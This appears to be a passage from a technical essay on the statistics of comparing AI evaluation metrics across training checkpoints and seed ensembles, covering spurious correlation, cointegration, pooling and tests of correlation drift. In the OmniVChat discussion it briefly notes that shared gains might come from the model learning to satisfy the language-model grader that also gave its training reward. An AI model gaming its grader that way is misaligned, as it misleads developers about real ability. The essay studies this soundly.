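With 51 checkpoints and $\phi=0.9$ for both metrics, the effective sample size $T_{\text{eff}}$ is 5.4. If the developer saves checkpoints twice as often over the same run, there are 102 of them, but neighbours are closer together, so $\phi$ rises to $\sqrt{0.9}$, or about 0.95. The effective sample size is still 5.4. Extra checkpoints can help average out measurement error in the scores, but they add almost no information about how the two abilities develop.

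Granger and Newbold explained that in a short, smooth series, each new value is so highly correlated with the one before it that it adds very little information. The changes between values are much less correlated with each other, so the two researchers recommended building models with both levels and changes and interpreting the results together.

### Levels, changes and blocks in one run

*OmniVChat* (He, Chu and colleagues, 2026) reports this comparison for a real training run, which used reinforcement learning to train a version of Alibaba's Qwen3-Omni to answer people who speak to it on video. The researchers saved a checkpoint every 20 steps for 1,000 steps. They scored the starting model and each checkpoint on three sets of dialogues, which gave 51 points per curve. They used a development set of 560 synthetic dialogues to choose the best checkpoint. The main benchmark had 2,800 synthetic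 dialogues, and the third set had 360 dialogues recorded by people. The sets shared no dialogues.

| Pair of scores | Levels | Changes between adjacent checkpoints | Changes between 100-step blocks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Development set and benchmark | 0.983 | 0.291 | 0.905 |
| Development set and human recordings | 0.963 | 0.087 | 0.933 |
| Benchmark and human recordings | 0.979 | 0.382 | 0.911 |

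The first column mostly reflects the rise in all three scores during training. Each score had a Spearman correlation of at least 0.932 with the training step. If two scores were related only through the step, their rank correlation would be roughly the product of their correlations with the step, which is at least 0.87. The observed rank correlations were between 0.912 and 0.956, so a more specific relationship between the scores would explain little beyond their shared rise.

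With the steady part of the rise removed, most of the agreement disappears (middle column). The benchmark and the human recordings moved in the same direction in only 28 of 50 intervals, close to the 25 expected by chance. But low correlations between changes don't prove that the abilities develop separately. Each change includes the measurement errors of two checkpoints, which doubles the noise variance, while the real progress made in 20 steps is small. The lowest correlation in the column is between the two smallest sets, where measurement error should be largest.

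For the third column, He and colleagues averaged the scores over blocks of five consecutive checkpoints and correlated the changes from one block to the next. In a simple model, noise alone could account for almost all of the rise from 0.382 to 0.911. Suppose that the benchmark and the human recordings share every real change and have independent measurement noise of the same size. The correlation between changes is then $q/(1+q)$, where $q$ is the variance of the real changes divided by the variance of the noise in them. A correlation of 0.382 implies $q=0.62$. If real changes are also independent from one interval to the next, the changes between five-checkpoint averages have 3.4 times the real variance and one fifth of the noise variance. This multiplies $q$ by 17, to 10.5, and gives a predicted correlation of 0.91.

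That agreement counts for less because the same model predicts 0.62 for the development set and the human recordings, well below the observed 0.933. The adjacent-change correlation of 0.087 is uncertain enough to explain some of this gap. The shape of learning curves may also contribute, since they tend to climb quickly and then flatten, and correlating changes removes a steady rise but not a shared slowdown. For example, if two metrics are measured over ten blocks, and each gain is half the previous one on the first metric and three quarters of the previous one on the second, their nine block-to-block changes correlate at 0.95 even though nothing else connects them.

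The correlation of 0.911 also comes from only nine changes. Fisher's formula gives it a confidence interval from about 0.63 to 0.98, assuming the changes are independent. Blocks of ten checkpoints gave correlations between 0.966 and 0.996, but from only four changes. He and colleagues caution that the small number of changes and their possible dependence over time limit what one can infer.

They also counted how often the block changes had the same sign. For each pair that includes the development set, the signs matched in eight of nine transitions (p = 0.039). The p-value is based on a 50% chance of a match, which is too low for scores that are both rising. If each score independently had an eight-in-nine chance of rising, the signs would match 80% of the time, and about 44% of runs would have at least eight matches out of nine.

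He et al. wanted to know whether training on synthetic dialogues also improves performance with real people. The scores rose together over this run, which is the relevant finding for that question. However, the language model that graded all three sets also supplied the training reward, so some of the shared progress could come from learning to satisfy that grader. For choosing between neighbouring checkpoints, the correlations between changes from one checkpoint to the next matter more. A small gain on the development set was almost no guide to whether the score on human recordings had also risen.

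A developer could estimate how much of the disagreement is noise by evaluating the same checkpoint several times with fresh random sampling. The spread of these scores measures the noise from variation in the model's answers, but it leaves out the error from using a limited set of questions. Some of that error can also affect score changes between checkpoints if training helps with certain questions more than others.

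### Removing a fitted trend

An analyst can instead detrend each metric by fitting a curve to it as a function of training step, then correlate the residuals. If the curves are straight lines, the result is the partial correlation from the previous section, with training step in place of general ability. Detrending doesn't double the noise the way differencing does, and it keeps slow movements that both metrics share around their trends.

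The weakness of subtracting a fitted curve is that the result depends on which curve the analyst chooses. A straight line fits scores that level off poorly. In the example of the two slowing metrics, subtracting a straight line from each leaves residuals that correlate at 0.97, because both scores start below their lines, rise above them and end below them again. A very flexible curve can follow the scores so closely that it also removes real shared movement. An analyst should therefore report the result for several reasonable curves. He and colleagues report no correlations with a fitted curve removed, so their results don't show how much of the agreement between blocks comes from a common slowdown.

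Detrending also fails if the scores behave like random walks. A random walk has no underlying line to return to, so the residuals from a fitted line still wander and can still produce nonsense correlations. The right remedy in that case is differencing. In a short run, it is often hard to tell whether the scores vary around a line or follow a random walk.

### Cointegration

Differencing and detrending both discard the long-run relationship between the levels of the two scores, which may be what a developer wants to know about. If the developer uses the line $y=a+bx$ to predict a score $y$ from a score $x$ that is easier to measure, they want the prediction errors to stay small throughout training, however far both scores rise.

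Econometricians call two wandering series cointegrated if some combination of them, such as $y-bx$, is stationary. A common analogy is a person walking a dog on a lead. Both may wander anywhere, but the lead limits the distance between them. Giles (2015), in *Illustrating Spurious Regressions*, defines a spurious regression as one between non-stationary series that are not cointegrated, and notes that a larger sample makes the problem worse.

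In the basic test, the analyst fits the line by least squares and then tests whether its residuals behave like a random walk. If they do, the fitted line may be spurious. If the residuals keep returning to zero, the two series share a long-run path. The residual test needs stricter thresholds than an ordinary random-walk test, because the least-squares fit has already made the residuals as small as possible.

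The test works less well on training runs than on economic series. With only fifty checkpoints, errors that fade slowly look much like a random walk, so the test will often miss a real relationship. Benchmark scores also can't follow a true random walk, because they have a floor and a ceiling.

A more serious problem is that any two metrics that improve at constant rates can pass the test, even if they are unconnected. In the table of six checkpoints, $y-1.25x$ has no trend because 1.25 is the ratio of the two rates of improvement. The remaining fluctuations are unrelated noise from the two metrics. This combination will predict well as long as both rates stay the same, but it gives no reason to expect that they will if the developer changes the data.

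### Justifying a cheaper test

Hangya and colleagues made multiple-choice versions of written tests, which cut the time needed to evaluate a checkpoint by a factor of 2 to 130. They justified these faster tests using correlations between score levels. Across eight models with at most ten checkpoints each, the within-run correlation between the original test and its main multiple-choice version averaged between 0.71 and 0.87, depending on the subject. They took a high correlation to mean that when the multiple-choice score rises or falls, the original score moves in the same direction.

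Correlations in levels can't establish this, as the OmniVChat results show. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, Hangya and colleagues found that the multiple-choice score improved rapidly early in training and then more slowly, while the score for written solutions improved suddenly later. A developer watching the multiple-choice score would have misjudged when the written solutions improved, even though the average correlation was 0.71.

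Trends can also produce a misleading negative correlation. For TriviaQA, a test of factual knowledge, Hangya and colleagues tried using the probability that the model assigns to the correct answer, which takes even less compute to measure. Its within-run correlation with the written test averaged −0.58, because this probability fell over training while the models got better at answering.

Hangya and colleagues also tested the proxy more directly by using it to make predictions. They fitted a line to the proxy and target scores at the previous three checkpoints, then used that line and the current proxy score to predict the current target score. With the main multiple-choice versions, the average error was between 0.025 and 0.054 on a scale from 0 to 1. But scores that change slowly are easy to predict without any proxy. Granger and Newbold observed that a forecast of no change often does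 adequately for smooth economic series, and that forecasters use it as a benchmark for more elaborate models. Hangya and colleagues' table of errors includes no such baseline, so it is unclear how much the proxy contributed to the predictions.

Despite the correlations, they advise against dropping the original tests altogether. They propose using the cheap tests for monitoring between occasional runs of the originals. Those runs would give a developer a chance to notice when the two tests diverge.

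### Correlations in a moving window

To see whether a relationship changes during training, a developer might compute the correlation over checkpoints 1 to 10, then 2 to 11, and so on, and plot the results. The plot will usually show long, smooth swings that look like gradual drift, even if the relationship is constant.

One reason is that consecutive windows of ten share nine checkpoints, so an unusual checkpoint affects ten estimates in a row. Even if the observations were independent and the true correlation were zero, a coefficient calculated from ten of them would have a standard deviation of about 0.33. The plotted line would therefore drift between large positive and negative values over roughly ten checkpoints. A run with 51 checkpoints has 42 such windows, but only five that don't overlap.

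Smooth series make the swings larger. Yule examined short segments of two waves with the same period, one a quarter of a cycle behind the other. Their correlation is zero over a full cycle. Over the first quarter, as one rises and the other falls, it is −0.92, and over the next quarter, as both fall, it is +0.92. The correlation keeps alternating even though the lag between the waves never changes.

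Slower learning can also lower the correlation within a window, even when the metrics' long-run relationship hasn't changed. Suppose both scores rise 10 points over an early window of ten checkpoints, with noise of 1 point. The expected correlation in levels is about 0.91. If the scores rise only 1 point over a late window with the same noise, the expected correlation drops to about 0.09, because there is too little progress to reveal the relationship.

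To judge such a plot, the developer can simulate many runs in which the relationship between the two metrics stays constant, using the real run's learning curves, noise and autocorrelation, and see how far the moving-window correlations swing. Testing the largest swing as if it had been chosen in advance would exaggerate the evidence, so locating a change within one series requires a test designed to find breaks. Repeating the whole training run to form an ensemble would address the problem more fully.

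## Repeating the training run to form an ensemble

Suppose the team trains ten models with the same recipe but different random seeds, stops every run at step 50,000, and gives each model both tests. Scores rise during training, but all ten models have had the same amount of it, so the rise can't make the two tests correlate. The correlation between the tests over the ten models is the across-run correlation at that step.

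The score of run $i$ at step $t$ is $x_{it}$, and the average over all $N$ runs at that step is $\bar x_t$. The across-run correlation is Pearson's coefficient with these step averages in place of the overall ones. Each step has its own coefficient, so the team can look at the relationship early and late in training separately.

### How pooling can reverse the sign

With ten runs and fifty checkpoints per run, it is tempting to put all 500 points into a single correlation. To see what goes wrong, split each deviation from the overall average $\bar x$ into two parts:

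$$x_{it}-\bar x=(x_{it}-\bar x_t)+(\bar x_t-\bar x)$$

Do the same for $y$, multiply the two expressions, and average over all runs and steps. Of the four products, the two that mix a run's deviation with a step's deviation disappear, because the runs' deviations from their step average add up to zero. With $T$ steps, this leaves

$$\operatorname{Cov}_{\text{pooled}}=\frac1T\sum_t \operatorname{Cov}_t+\operatorname{Cov}(\bar x_t,\bar y_t)$$

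The pooled covariance is the average covariance within steps plus the covariance of the step averages. The same identity holds for variances.

Suppose both metrics have a variance of 1 and a correlation of −0.5 across runs at each training step, so their covariance is −0.5. Suppose also that both learning curves rise, and that the step averages have variances of 9 and a covariance of 9. When all runs and steps are pooled, each metric's variance is 1 + 9 = 10 and their covariance is −0.5 + 9 = 8.5. The pooled correlation is therefore 8.5/10 = +0.85, although at every step the runs that do better on one metric tend to do worse on the other.

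These invented scores, written as $x$, $y$, have the same proportions, with every variance and covariance doubled:

| Step | Run A | Run B | Run C | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 42, 19 | 39, 19 | 39, 22 | 40, 20 |
| 2 | 45, 22 | 42, 22 | 42, 25 | 43, 23 |
| 3 | 48, 25 | 45, 25 | 45, 28 | 46, 26 |
| 4 | 51, 28 | 48, 28 | 48, 31 | 49, 29 |
| 5 | 54, 31 | 51, 31 | 51, 34 | 52, 32 |

Both scores rise by 3 points per step in every run, so the within-run correlation is 1. The across-run correlation is −0.5 at each step, and the pooled correlation is 0.85. If $x$ is the quick test and the team releases the run that scores highest on it, the team will choose run A, which ties for the worst score on the slow test.

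Even a shallow learning curve can hide a negative relationship. If the variances and covariance of the step averages all equal $S^2$, the pooled correlation in this example is $(S^2-0.5)/(S^2+1)$. It reaches zero at $S^2=0.5$, when the averages vary less over training than the runs vary among themselves.

### Why one long run is no substitute

In an ergodic system, averages over time match averages over an ensemble. Bódai and colleagues extended this idea to correlations, so that the expected correlation over time should equal the correlation across simulations. They rejected that hypothesis for their climate model. They also found that shifts in the averages contributed little to the mismatch, so removing a trend would not have fixed it.

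Training runs can fail to be ergodic for similar reasons. The relationship between metrics may change during training, in which case a correlation over time mixes its early and late values. A run's differences from the average can also persist throughout training. In the table, run A is 2 points above the average learning curve on $x$ and 1 point below it on $y$ at every step. The −0.5 can't be estimated from run A alone, however long it trains, because it comes from differences between A, B and C.

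Real runs do seem to keep some of their differences. In *PolyPythias*, van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025) trained small language models from several seeds and compared their answers to multiple-choice questions using Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement at chance level. From about step 10,000 to the end of training, each run's answers grew closer to its own final answers, but agreement between seeds stayed near 0.5, so following one run to the end would not have revealed what the others answered.

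A single run can still give a rough idea of how much one metric varies between seeds. In *Signal and Noise*, Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues (2025) trained ten models with different starting weights and ten with different data orders. Benchmarks whose scores fluctuated more over the last checkpoints of a run also varied more between runs. This fluctuation accounted for 82% of the differences between benchmarks in how much scores varied with starting weights, and 86% in how much they varied with data order. But this result concerns the spread of each metric separately, so it doesn't justify using the correlation between two metrics within a run in place of their correlation across runs.

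Climate researchers also have to wait until an ensemble no longer depends on its starting conditions, which they choose somewhat arbitrarily. Herein and colleagues discarded the first 40 years of most of their simulations for this reason. A training ensemble doesn't need a waiting period if each run starts from scratch, because the recipe specifies how to draw the starting weights. Any lasting effect of those weights is part of the variation the team wants to measure. This argument fails if all the runs start from the same checkpoint, because the results then depend on that checkpoint.

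### The ensembles that exist

Early public ensembles were small or had few checkpoints. According to van der Wal and colleagues, the MultiBERTs (2022) include 25 finished versions of the language model BERT, but intermediate checkpoints for only five of them. A 2021 project trained ten GPT-2 models at two sizes and saved 600 checkpoints of each.

Madaan, Singh and colleagues (2024) trained ten larger models, each with 7 billion parameters, for *Quantifying Variance in Evaluation Benchmarks*. The runs used the same data in the same order and differed only in their starting weights. The standard deviation of scores between runs, averaged over checkpoints, ranged from 0.21 points on HellaSwag, a test of everyday reasoning with about 10,000 questions, to 2.15 on COPA, which has only 100. On the benchmarks they plotted, this spread stayed fairly constant as scores rose.

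The PolyPythias add nine new runs to the original one at each of five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters. Accuracy was generally consistent across seeds, except in two of the fifty runs, both with 410 million parameters, where training loss suddenly spiked and accuracy dropped. Van der Wal and colleagues also divided each run into phases using statistics of its weights. Long before their scores fell behind, the two outliers entered one of these phases early, and they never made the normal transition to the next. But reliable predictions of final accuracy needed at least 120,000 of the 143,000 training steps, which is too late for a usable early warning.

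Most of these models have only been pretrained, so they have no trained refusal behaviour to measure. In *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026) built an ensemble of safety-trained models. They started with public models of 1 billion parameters, trained on 25 data recipes with three pretraining seeds each. From each model they made two safety-trained versions, differing only in the order of the post-training examples, for a total of 150 models, or six per recipe.

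| Ensemble | Parameters | Runs | What differs between runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Madaan and colleagues | 7 billion | 10 | Starting weights |
| van der Wal and colleagues | 14 to 410 million | 10 at each of 5 sizes | Starting weights and data order together |
| Heineman and colleagues | 1 billion | 20 | Starting weights in 10, data order in 10 |
| Chang and colleagues | 1 billion | 6 for each of 25 recipes | Pretraining seed (3) and post-training seed (2) |

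Researchers built these ensembles mainly to measure how much scores or answers vary, rather than how two metrics vary together. Readers can often calculate correlations across runs from the released models or results, although the checkpoints of the 7-billion-parameter runs were not public as of early 2025.

Several recent projects have repeated later training stages, usually with three to five seeds. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) fine-tuned models five times in each setting. Harmfulness rose every time, but by different amounts. *Why2Speak* (2026) repeated reinforcement learning with three seeds for each of two objectives. Under one objective, the three runs gave values of +0.046, −0.070 and +0.110 for the same behavioural effect. The differences between runs were larger than the difference between the two objectives. *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives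 Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026) repeated pretraining at 3 billion parameters with three seeds. The average score on standard tasks varied by only 0.5 points between seeds, while the estimated effect of the new method on a grammar test ranged from −0.3 to +0.9.

Three seeds are enough to show that a result is unstable, but too few to estimate a correlation, because Fisher's standard error, $1/\sqrt{N-3}$, is infinite when $N=3$.

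### How many runs

An ensemble's clear advantage over a panel of finished models from a few developers is that runs with independently drawn seeds are independent given the recipe. But small ensembles estimate correlations imprecisely. With an observed correlation of −0.5, Fisher's 95% interval is −0.86 to +0.19 for ten runs and −0.73 to −0.17 for thirty. A team needs about thirty runs for an 80% chance of detecting a true correlation of this size. Herein and colleagues had between 35 and 100 simulations per ensemble and still found the coefficients for individual years too noisy to interpret. More checkpoints don't solve this, because successive checkpoints of a run are not independent.

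Combining ensembles can help if the across-run correlation is the same in all of them. An analyst would first standardise the scores within each ensemble, to remove differences between the averages, and then pool them. Ten runs at each of five sizes provide 5 × 9 = 45 independent deviations, because estimating each ensemble's average removes one. The interval around a correlation of −0.5 would narrow to roughly −0.69 to −0.25. Ten runs per size are too few to test well whether the correlation is the same at every size.

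Fisher's formula also assumes normally distributed scores, and failed runs can make the distribution far from normal. Suppose two metrics are unrelated among eight successful runs, but two failed runs score five standard deviations lower on both. The expected correlation over all ten is about 0.80. This reflects the failed runs' low scores on both metrics and doesn't help in choosing among the eight successful ones. A team should report the correlation with and without failed runs, and decide what counts as a failure before looking at the scores.

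### Which chance factors to vary

To predict what another run of the same recipe would do, the simplest choice is to vary everything that would differ in practice. Van der Wal and colleagues changed the starting weights and the data order together, so their ensemble shows the combined effect but not how much each contributes. Madaan and colleagues kept the data order fixed, which isolates the effect of the starting weights but leaves out variation due to order. Because every run in their design receives an unusual batch of data at the same step, subtracting the ensemble average removes any effect the batch has on all of them.

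Chang and colleagues tested how much starting weights and data order affect which harmful prompts a model refuses. For every pair of models, they correlated the refusal rates prompt by prompt. This measures how similar two models are across prompts, not how two metrics correlate across runs, but it shows how much chance can change a model. The correlation was 0.822 both for pairs that shared only their starting weights and for pairs that shared only their data order, no higher than the 0.823 for pairs that shared neither.

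They also repeated a pretraining run with the same seed. Calculations on graphics processors don't always give exactly the same result, and these small differences can grow during training. Fixing the seed made the runs only slightly more similar, with an average correlation of 0.844, compared with 0.814 for runs with different seeds. The correlation was 0.985 for two post-trained copies of one pretrained model.

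### Branching from one pretrained model

Pretraining usually takes most of the compute. Chang and colleagues say each 7-billion-parameter run in the 2024 ensemble took about 15,000 hours on an A100 graphics processor, or 150,000 hours for all ten. Heineman and colleagues used 23,000 hours for their twenty smaller runs. A team can avoid most of this computation by pretraining once and repeating only the post-training.

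Branching an ensemble from one pretrained model avoids repeating pretraining, but it ignores differences between pretraining runs. Chang and colleagues attributed 49% of the variance in their models' average safety scores to the data recipe, 32% to the pretraining run and 19% to the post-training seed. A branched ensemble would therefore capture only 19/(32 + 19), or about 37%, of the variance within a recipe. This share is uncertain because the interval for the pretraining part runs from 16% to 59%. Earlier work on BERT, which Chang and colleagues cite, found that the fine-tuning seed caused more disagreement on ordinary language tasks than the pretraining seed. The relative size of the two effects may therefore depend on the type of model and on what the team measures.

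Branching can also change the sign of the correlation. The covariance formula applies again, with pretrained models in place of steps. The total covariance is the average covariance among branches of the same pretrained model plus the covariance of the pretrained models' average scores. Suppose some pretrained models are better than others on both tests, while extra refusal training raises one score and lowers the other. The across-run correlation could then be negative among branches of one model and positive across full repetitions of the recipe.

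How much of training to repeat depends on what the team is deciding. A team that has finished pretraining and wants to compare several post-trained versions needs the correlation between metrics across post-training runs that start from the same pretrained model. To predict what would happen if it started again, it needs to repeat the whole run, including pretraining. A compromise is to pretrain a few models and post-train each several times. This lets the team estimate the contributions of pretraining and post-training separately, although the estimate for pretraining will rest on very few models.

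### Which steps to compare

Both metrics should have risen above their floor. After 210 billion tokens, the ten 7-billion-parameter models averaged 25.9% on MMLU, where guessing gives 25%. The differences between these runs' scores are mostly luck, so MMLU would correlate weakly with almost any other metric at that point. On a version in which the model completes the answer instead of choosing a letter, the same models averaged 37.5%. Madaan and colleagues also trained one 13-billion-parameter model for longer, and its score on the standard version jumped at around 800 billion tokens. An across-run correlation involving MMLU could change abruptly then, simply because the scores have started to reflect ability.

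High agreement early in training can also be misleading. In the PolyPythias, agreement between seeds peaked at about 0.7 around step 1,000, when accuracy was only beginning to improve. Van der Wal and colleagues suspect that the models were all choosing the same wrong default answers.

Comparing runs at the same step removes the shared trend completely only if the runs learn at the same pace. Suppose the two scores rise by $g_x$ and $g_y$ points per step, and some runs are ahead of others, with a standard deviation of $s$ steps. To a first approximation, the difference in pace adds $g_x g_y s^2$ to the covariance. For example, suppose both scores rise 1 point per 1,000 steps, $s$ is 1,000 steps, and each score also varies independently with a standard deviation of 1 point. The correlation across runs is then 0.5, only because the faster runs are further along.

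In the PolyPythias, differences in pace between runs should matter more at some sizes than at others. The 160-million-parameter models entered the third of the five training phases at about step 18,000, give or take 800 steps, while the 410-million-parameter models entered it at about step 35,000, give or take 24,100. Comparisons late in training are safer because learning curves are flatter, so pace affects the scores less. A team can also compare runs at the same training loss, but that leaves out any real tendency of faster learners to behave differently at a given step.

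### How often to repeat each evaluation

Runs of the same recipe usually have similar scores, so measurement error can hide the differences between them. Call the share of a metric's variance between runs that is real its reliability, $R$. If the errors in the two metrics are independent, the observed correlation is

$$r_{\text{observed}}=r_{\text{true}}\sqrt{R_x R_y}$$

If both metrics have a reliability of 0.5, a true correlation of 0.8 appears as 0.4. Averaging each metric over $k$ repetitions of the training run raises its reliability from $R$ to $kR/(1+(k-1)R)$. Four repetitions raise the reliability from 0.5 to 0.8 and the observed correlation from 0.4 to 0.64. Dividing the observed correlation by the square root of the product of the two reliabilities corrects for noise, but it widens the confidence interval by the same factor.

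*From 12 to 200 Demonstrations* (2026) measured this noise by retesting the same checkpoints of models that control a robot arm. For one type of model, four seeds differed no more than repeated tests of a single checkpoint would. For another, the seeds differed by more than that, scoring 3, 9, 3 and 6 out of 10 after the same training. In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026), variation between repeated fine-tuning runs was about twice as large as the sampling error that researchers usually quote. A team therefore can't assume that either training or testing is the larger source of variation.

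The usual confidence interval for a benchmark score includes the luck of drawing an easy or difficult set of questions, so it can be much wider than the variation between training runs. On COPA, the 95% margin was 8.3 points, while the standard deviation between seeds was 2.15. All ten models answered the same questions, so much of that luck affected them equally, but a particular question can still favour one run over another. The team can check for this by splitting the questions into random halves and correlating the runs' scores on the two halves. A weak correlation means that the ranking of the runs depends heavily on the choice of questions. When their measures of gender bias varied widely, Van der Wal and colleagues suspected unreliable benchmarks rather than real differences in bias.

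Repeating a test often takes much less compute than training again, as *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (2026) notes in explaining why most of its results come from a single model. But Heineman and colleagues used 94,000 hours of processor time on evaluation across their whole study, about four times as much as they used to train the twenty models. Once both metrics are reasonably reliable, repeating the tests further adds little, and the compute is better used for more training runs.

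### From small ensembles to a frontier model

A frontier developer usually pretrains its largest model once. That gives only one sample of the models the recipe could have produced, so the correlation between scores across runs can't be calculated. An ensemble of small models can show how much each score varies by chance and whether the scores vary together, but these patterns may differ at a larger scale.

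Some evidence suggests that small models are informative about larger ones. Chang and colleagues found that, on one data recipe, refusal patterns were more correlated between models that shared a pretraining run than between models that shared only the recipe. The difference in correlation was 0.20 at 150 million parameters, 0.21 at 300 million and 0.17 at 1 billion. Other results suggest that variation between runs changes with size. *Correctness vs Efficiency* (2026) repeated reinforcement learning for coding with three seeds and found that the standard deviation of the success rate was 0.7 to 1.0 points at 7 billion parameters and no more than about 0.5 at 32 billion. The only two outliers in the PolyPythias were at the largest size, so the four smaller ensembles showed no failures of that kind.

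Van der Wal and colleagues also report correlations of 0.94 to 0.99 between model sizes for measures of how the models represent language, and conclude that small models are a strong guide to larger ones. These correlations are between whole training trajectories, so much of the agreement could come from learning curves of similar shape. They don't show that runs deviate from those curves in the same way at different sizes.

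Even a correlation that held at every size would not predict the frontier model's slow-test score from its quick one. The across-run line is

$$\hat y=\bar y_t+b_t\,(x-\bar x_t)$$

where $b_t$ is the slope over runs at step $t$. To use it, the developer needs the averages $\bar x_t$ and $\bar y_t$ for the frontier recipe. One run provides a score of, say, 80 on the quick test, but no way to tell whether that is high or low for the recipe.

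The scatter around the line is more useful. If slow-test scores have a standard deviation of 3 points between small runs and correlate at 0.6 with the quick test, the standard deviation around the line is $3\sqrt{1-0.6^2}=2.4$ points. Two models with the same recipe and the same quick-test score would typically differ by about 3.4 points on the slow test. If the same scatter applied to the frontier model, a predicted score only 2 points above the safety threshold would be too close to rely on, even if the developer knew the averages. A larger scatter in small models is a reason to require a wider margin, but a smaller scatter is weaker evidence that a narrow margin is enough, because the outliers appeared only at 410 million parameters.

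The developer can get more direct evidence by repeating the last stage of training on the frontier model, especially if that stage is short. The resulting models would have the same size, data and pretraining as the frontier model. They would not capture variation between pretraining runs, which the developer could estimate only from smaller models.

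## Testing whether the correlation stays constant

If a team measures the correlation across runs between its quick and slow tests at several training steps, it will get a different number each time, even if the underlying relationship never changes. To claim drift, the team has to show that the correlations differ by more than chance would produce.

The null hypothesis is that the true correlation has the same value, $r_0$, at every step. Herein and colleagues used this null hypothesis for their climate simulations because the opposite hypothesis, that the correlation changes, is too vague to test. It could change by any amount and in any pattern, and each possibility predicts different data. A test produces a p-value, the probability of differences at least as large as those observed if the correlation is constant. By convention, analysts reject the null hypothesis when the p-value is below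 0.05.

Most of the tests use Fisher's transformed correlation, $z=\operatorname{artanh}(r)$. When $r$ is computed from $N$ independent runs, $z$ has a standard deviation of about $1/\sqrt{N-3}$ whatever the true correlation, so the analyst knows in advance how much the estimates should scatter if that correlation stays constant.

### Comparing two steps

Suppose the team trains separate ensembles of $N_1$ and $N_2$ runs and stops them at two different steps. The variances of two independent estimates add up, so if the correlation is constant,

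$$Z=\frac{z_1-z_2}{\sqrt{\dfrac{1}{N_1-3}+\dfrac{1}{N_2-3}}}$$

has a standard normal distribution, and it falls outside ±1.96 only 5% of the time. The test can detect a difference in either direction, but it gives no information about the steps in between.

The same formula can compare two panels of finished models, such as an old generation and a new one, although models from one developer are less independent than runs with different seeds. With seven models in each panel, the difference between the two $z$ values has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{1/4+1/4}=0.71$, so the team can claim drift only if the values differ by at least 1.39. If the correlation across the old models is −0.64, as in the seven-model panel from Wang and colleagues, the correlation across the new ones would have to be above +0.56.

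### Comparing several steps at once

For $K$ steps with separate ensembles of equal size, the homogeneity statistic measures how far the estimates lie from their average:

$$Q=(N-3)\sum_{t=1}^{K}(z_t-\bar z)^2$$

If the correlation is constant, $Q$ follows a chi-squared distribution with $K-1$ degrees of freedom, because estimating the average uses one. If the ensembles differ in size, the analyst weights each step by its own $N_t-3$ in both the average and the sum.

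Suppose the team trains 28 runs for each of three steps, 84 in all, and gets correlations of 0.8, 0.7 and 0.4:

| Step | $r$ | $z$ | $z-\bar z$ | Squared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 0.8 | 1.099 | 0.302 | 0.091 |
| Middle | 0.7 | 0.867 | 0.071 | 0.005 |
| Late | 0.4 | 0.424 | −0.373 | 0.139 |

The squares add up to 0.235, so $Q=25\times0.235=5.88$. With two degrees of freedom, the p-value is $e^{-Q/2}=0.053$. This is just above the 0.05 threshold, so the team can't reject the hypothesis that the correlation is constant.

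Suppose the team had decided before training to compare only the early and late ensembles. Then $Z=(1.099-0.424)/\sqrt{2/25}=2.39$, the p-value is 0.017, and the team would reject the hypothesis that the correlation is constant.

Both calculations are correct. $Q$ splits exactly into two parts, 5.69 from the difference between early and late (the square of 2.39) and 0.19 from the gap between the middle step and the average of the other two. Nearly all the evidence is in the early-late difference, and the threshold for testing that difference alone is only 3.84. The threshold for $Q$ is 5.99 because both parts vary by chance. But $Q$ can detect a correlation that dips in the middle and recovers, which the early-late comparison would miss. If the true correlations were 0.8, 0.7 and 0.4, the planned early-late comparison would detect the change about 66% of the time and $Q$ about 57%.

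The team has to choose which two steps to compare before seeing the results. Three steps give three pairs, and if the team tests whichever pair is furthest apart, it will find a p-value below 0.05 in 12% of cases where the correlation is constant. With ten steps there are 45 pairs, and the false alarm rate is more than 50%. Here, correcting for picking the largest of three differences raises the p-value from 0.017 to 0.045. That is just below the usual threshold of 0.05, and the p-value for $Q$ is just above it, so without a planned comparison these results are borderline.

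A known change in training is a good reason to plan a comparison. For example, if the team switches to new data, it could compare the last step before the switch with a step well after it.

### Trends and scatter

$Q$ takes no account of the order of the steps. It would be 5.88 for correlations of 0.4, 0.8 and 0.7 too. The Mann-Kendall test uses only the order. It looks at every pair of steps and counts how often the later estimate is higher, minus how often it is lower:

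$$S=\sum_{s<t}\operatorname{sign}(z_t-z_s)$$

If the estimates are independent and come from the same distribution, $S$ has mean zero and variance $K(K-1)(2K+5)/18$. With more than about ten steps, the analyst can divide $S$ by its standard deviation and treat the result as approximately normal. The test doesn't assume a particular distribution. It gives the same result for $r$ and $z$ because the transformation between them preserves order.

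The Mann-Kendall test needs correlation estimates from several training steps. Three estimates have only six possible orders, so the two-sided p-value can't be lower than 0.33. Five estimates that each fall below the last give a p-value of 0.017, but this rises to 0.083 if one neighbouring pair is out of order. The test can detect a consistent rise or fall, even if it follows a curve. It tends to miss a rise followed by a fall, because the increases and decreases cancel in the test statistic.

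The Kolmogorov-Smirnov test checks whether the estimates scatter as much as they should. It uses the largest gap between the observed distribution of the estimates and the expected normal one:

$$D=\max_z\left|F_K(z)-\Phi\!\left((z-m)\sqrt{N-3}\right)\right|$$

Here $F_K(z)$ is the share of the $K$ estimates that are at or below $z$, $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution, and $m$ is the mean. Drift spreads the estimates out and makes $D$ larger. Nobody knows the true mean, so Herein and colleagues tried a fine grid of values for $m$ and kept the highest p-value. This makes the test lenient, since it rejects constancy only if no value of $m$ on the grid fits.

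### Four climate ensembles

Herein and colleagues applied both tests to the correlation between the Pacific pressure difference and summer rainfall in northern India, with one estimate per year. They also used a t-test to compare the average $z$ in the first and second halves of each period. The p-values were:

| Simulations | Number | Years | Scatter (Kolmogorov-Smirnov) | First half against second (t-test) | Trend (Mann-Kendall) |
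|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Historical conditions | 100 | 1890–2005 | 0.99 | 0.00020 | 0.000021 |
| High emissions | 77 | 2006–2099 | 0.75 | 0.76 | 0.58 |
| Carbon dioxide rising 1% a year | 68 | 1890–1999 | 0.60 | 0.64 | 0.25 |
| A different climate model, historical then high emissions | 35 | 1960–2100 | 0.83 | 0.072 | 0.20 |

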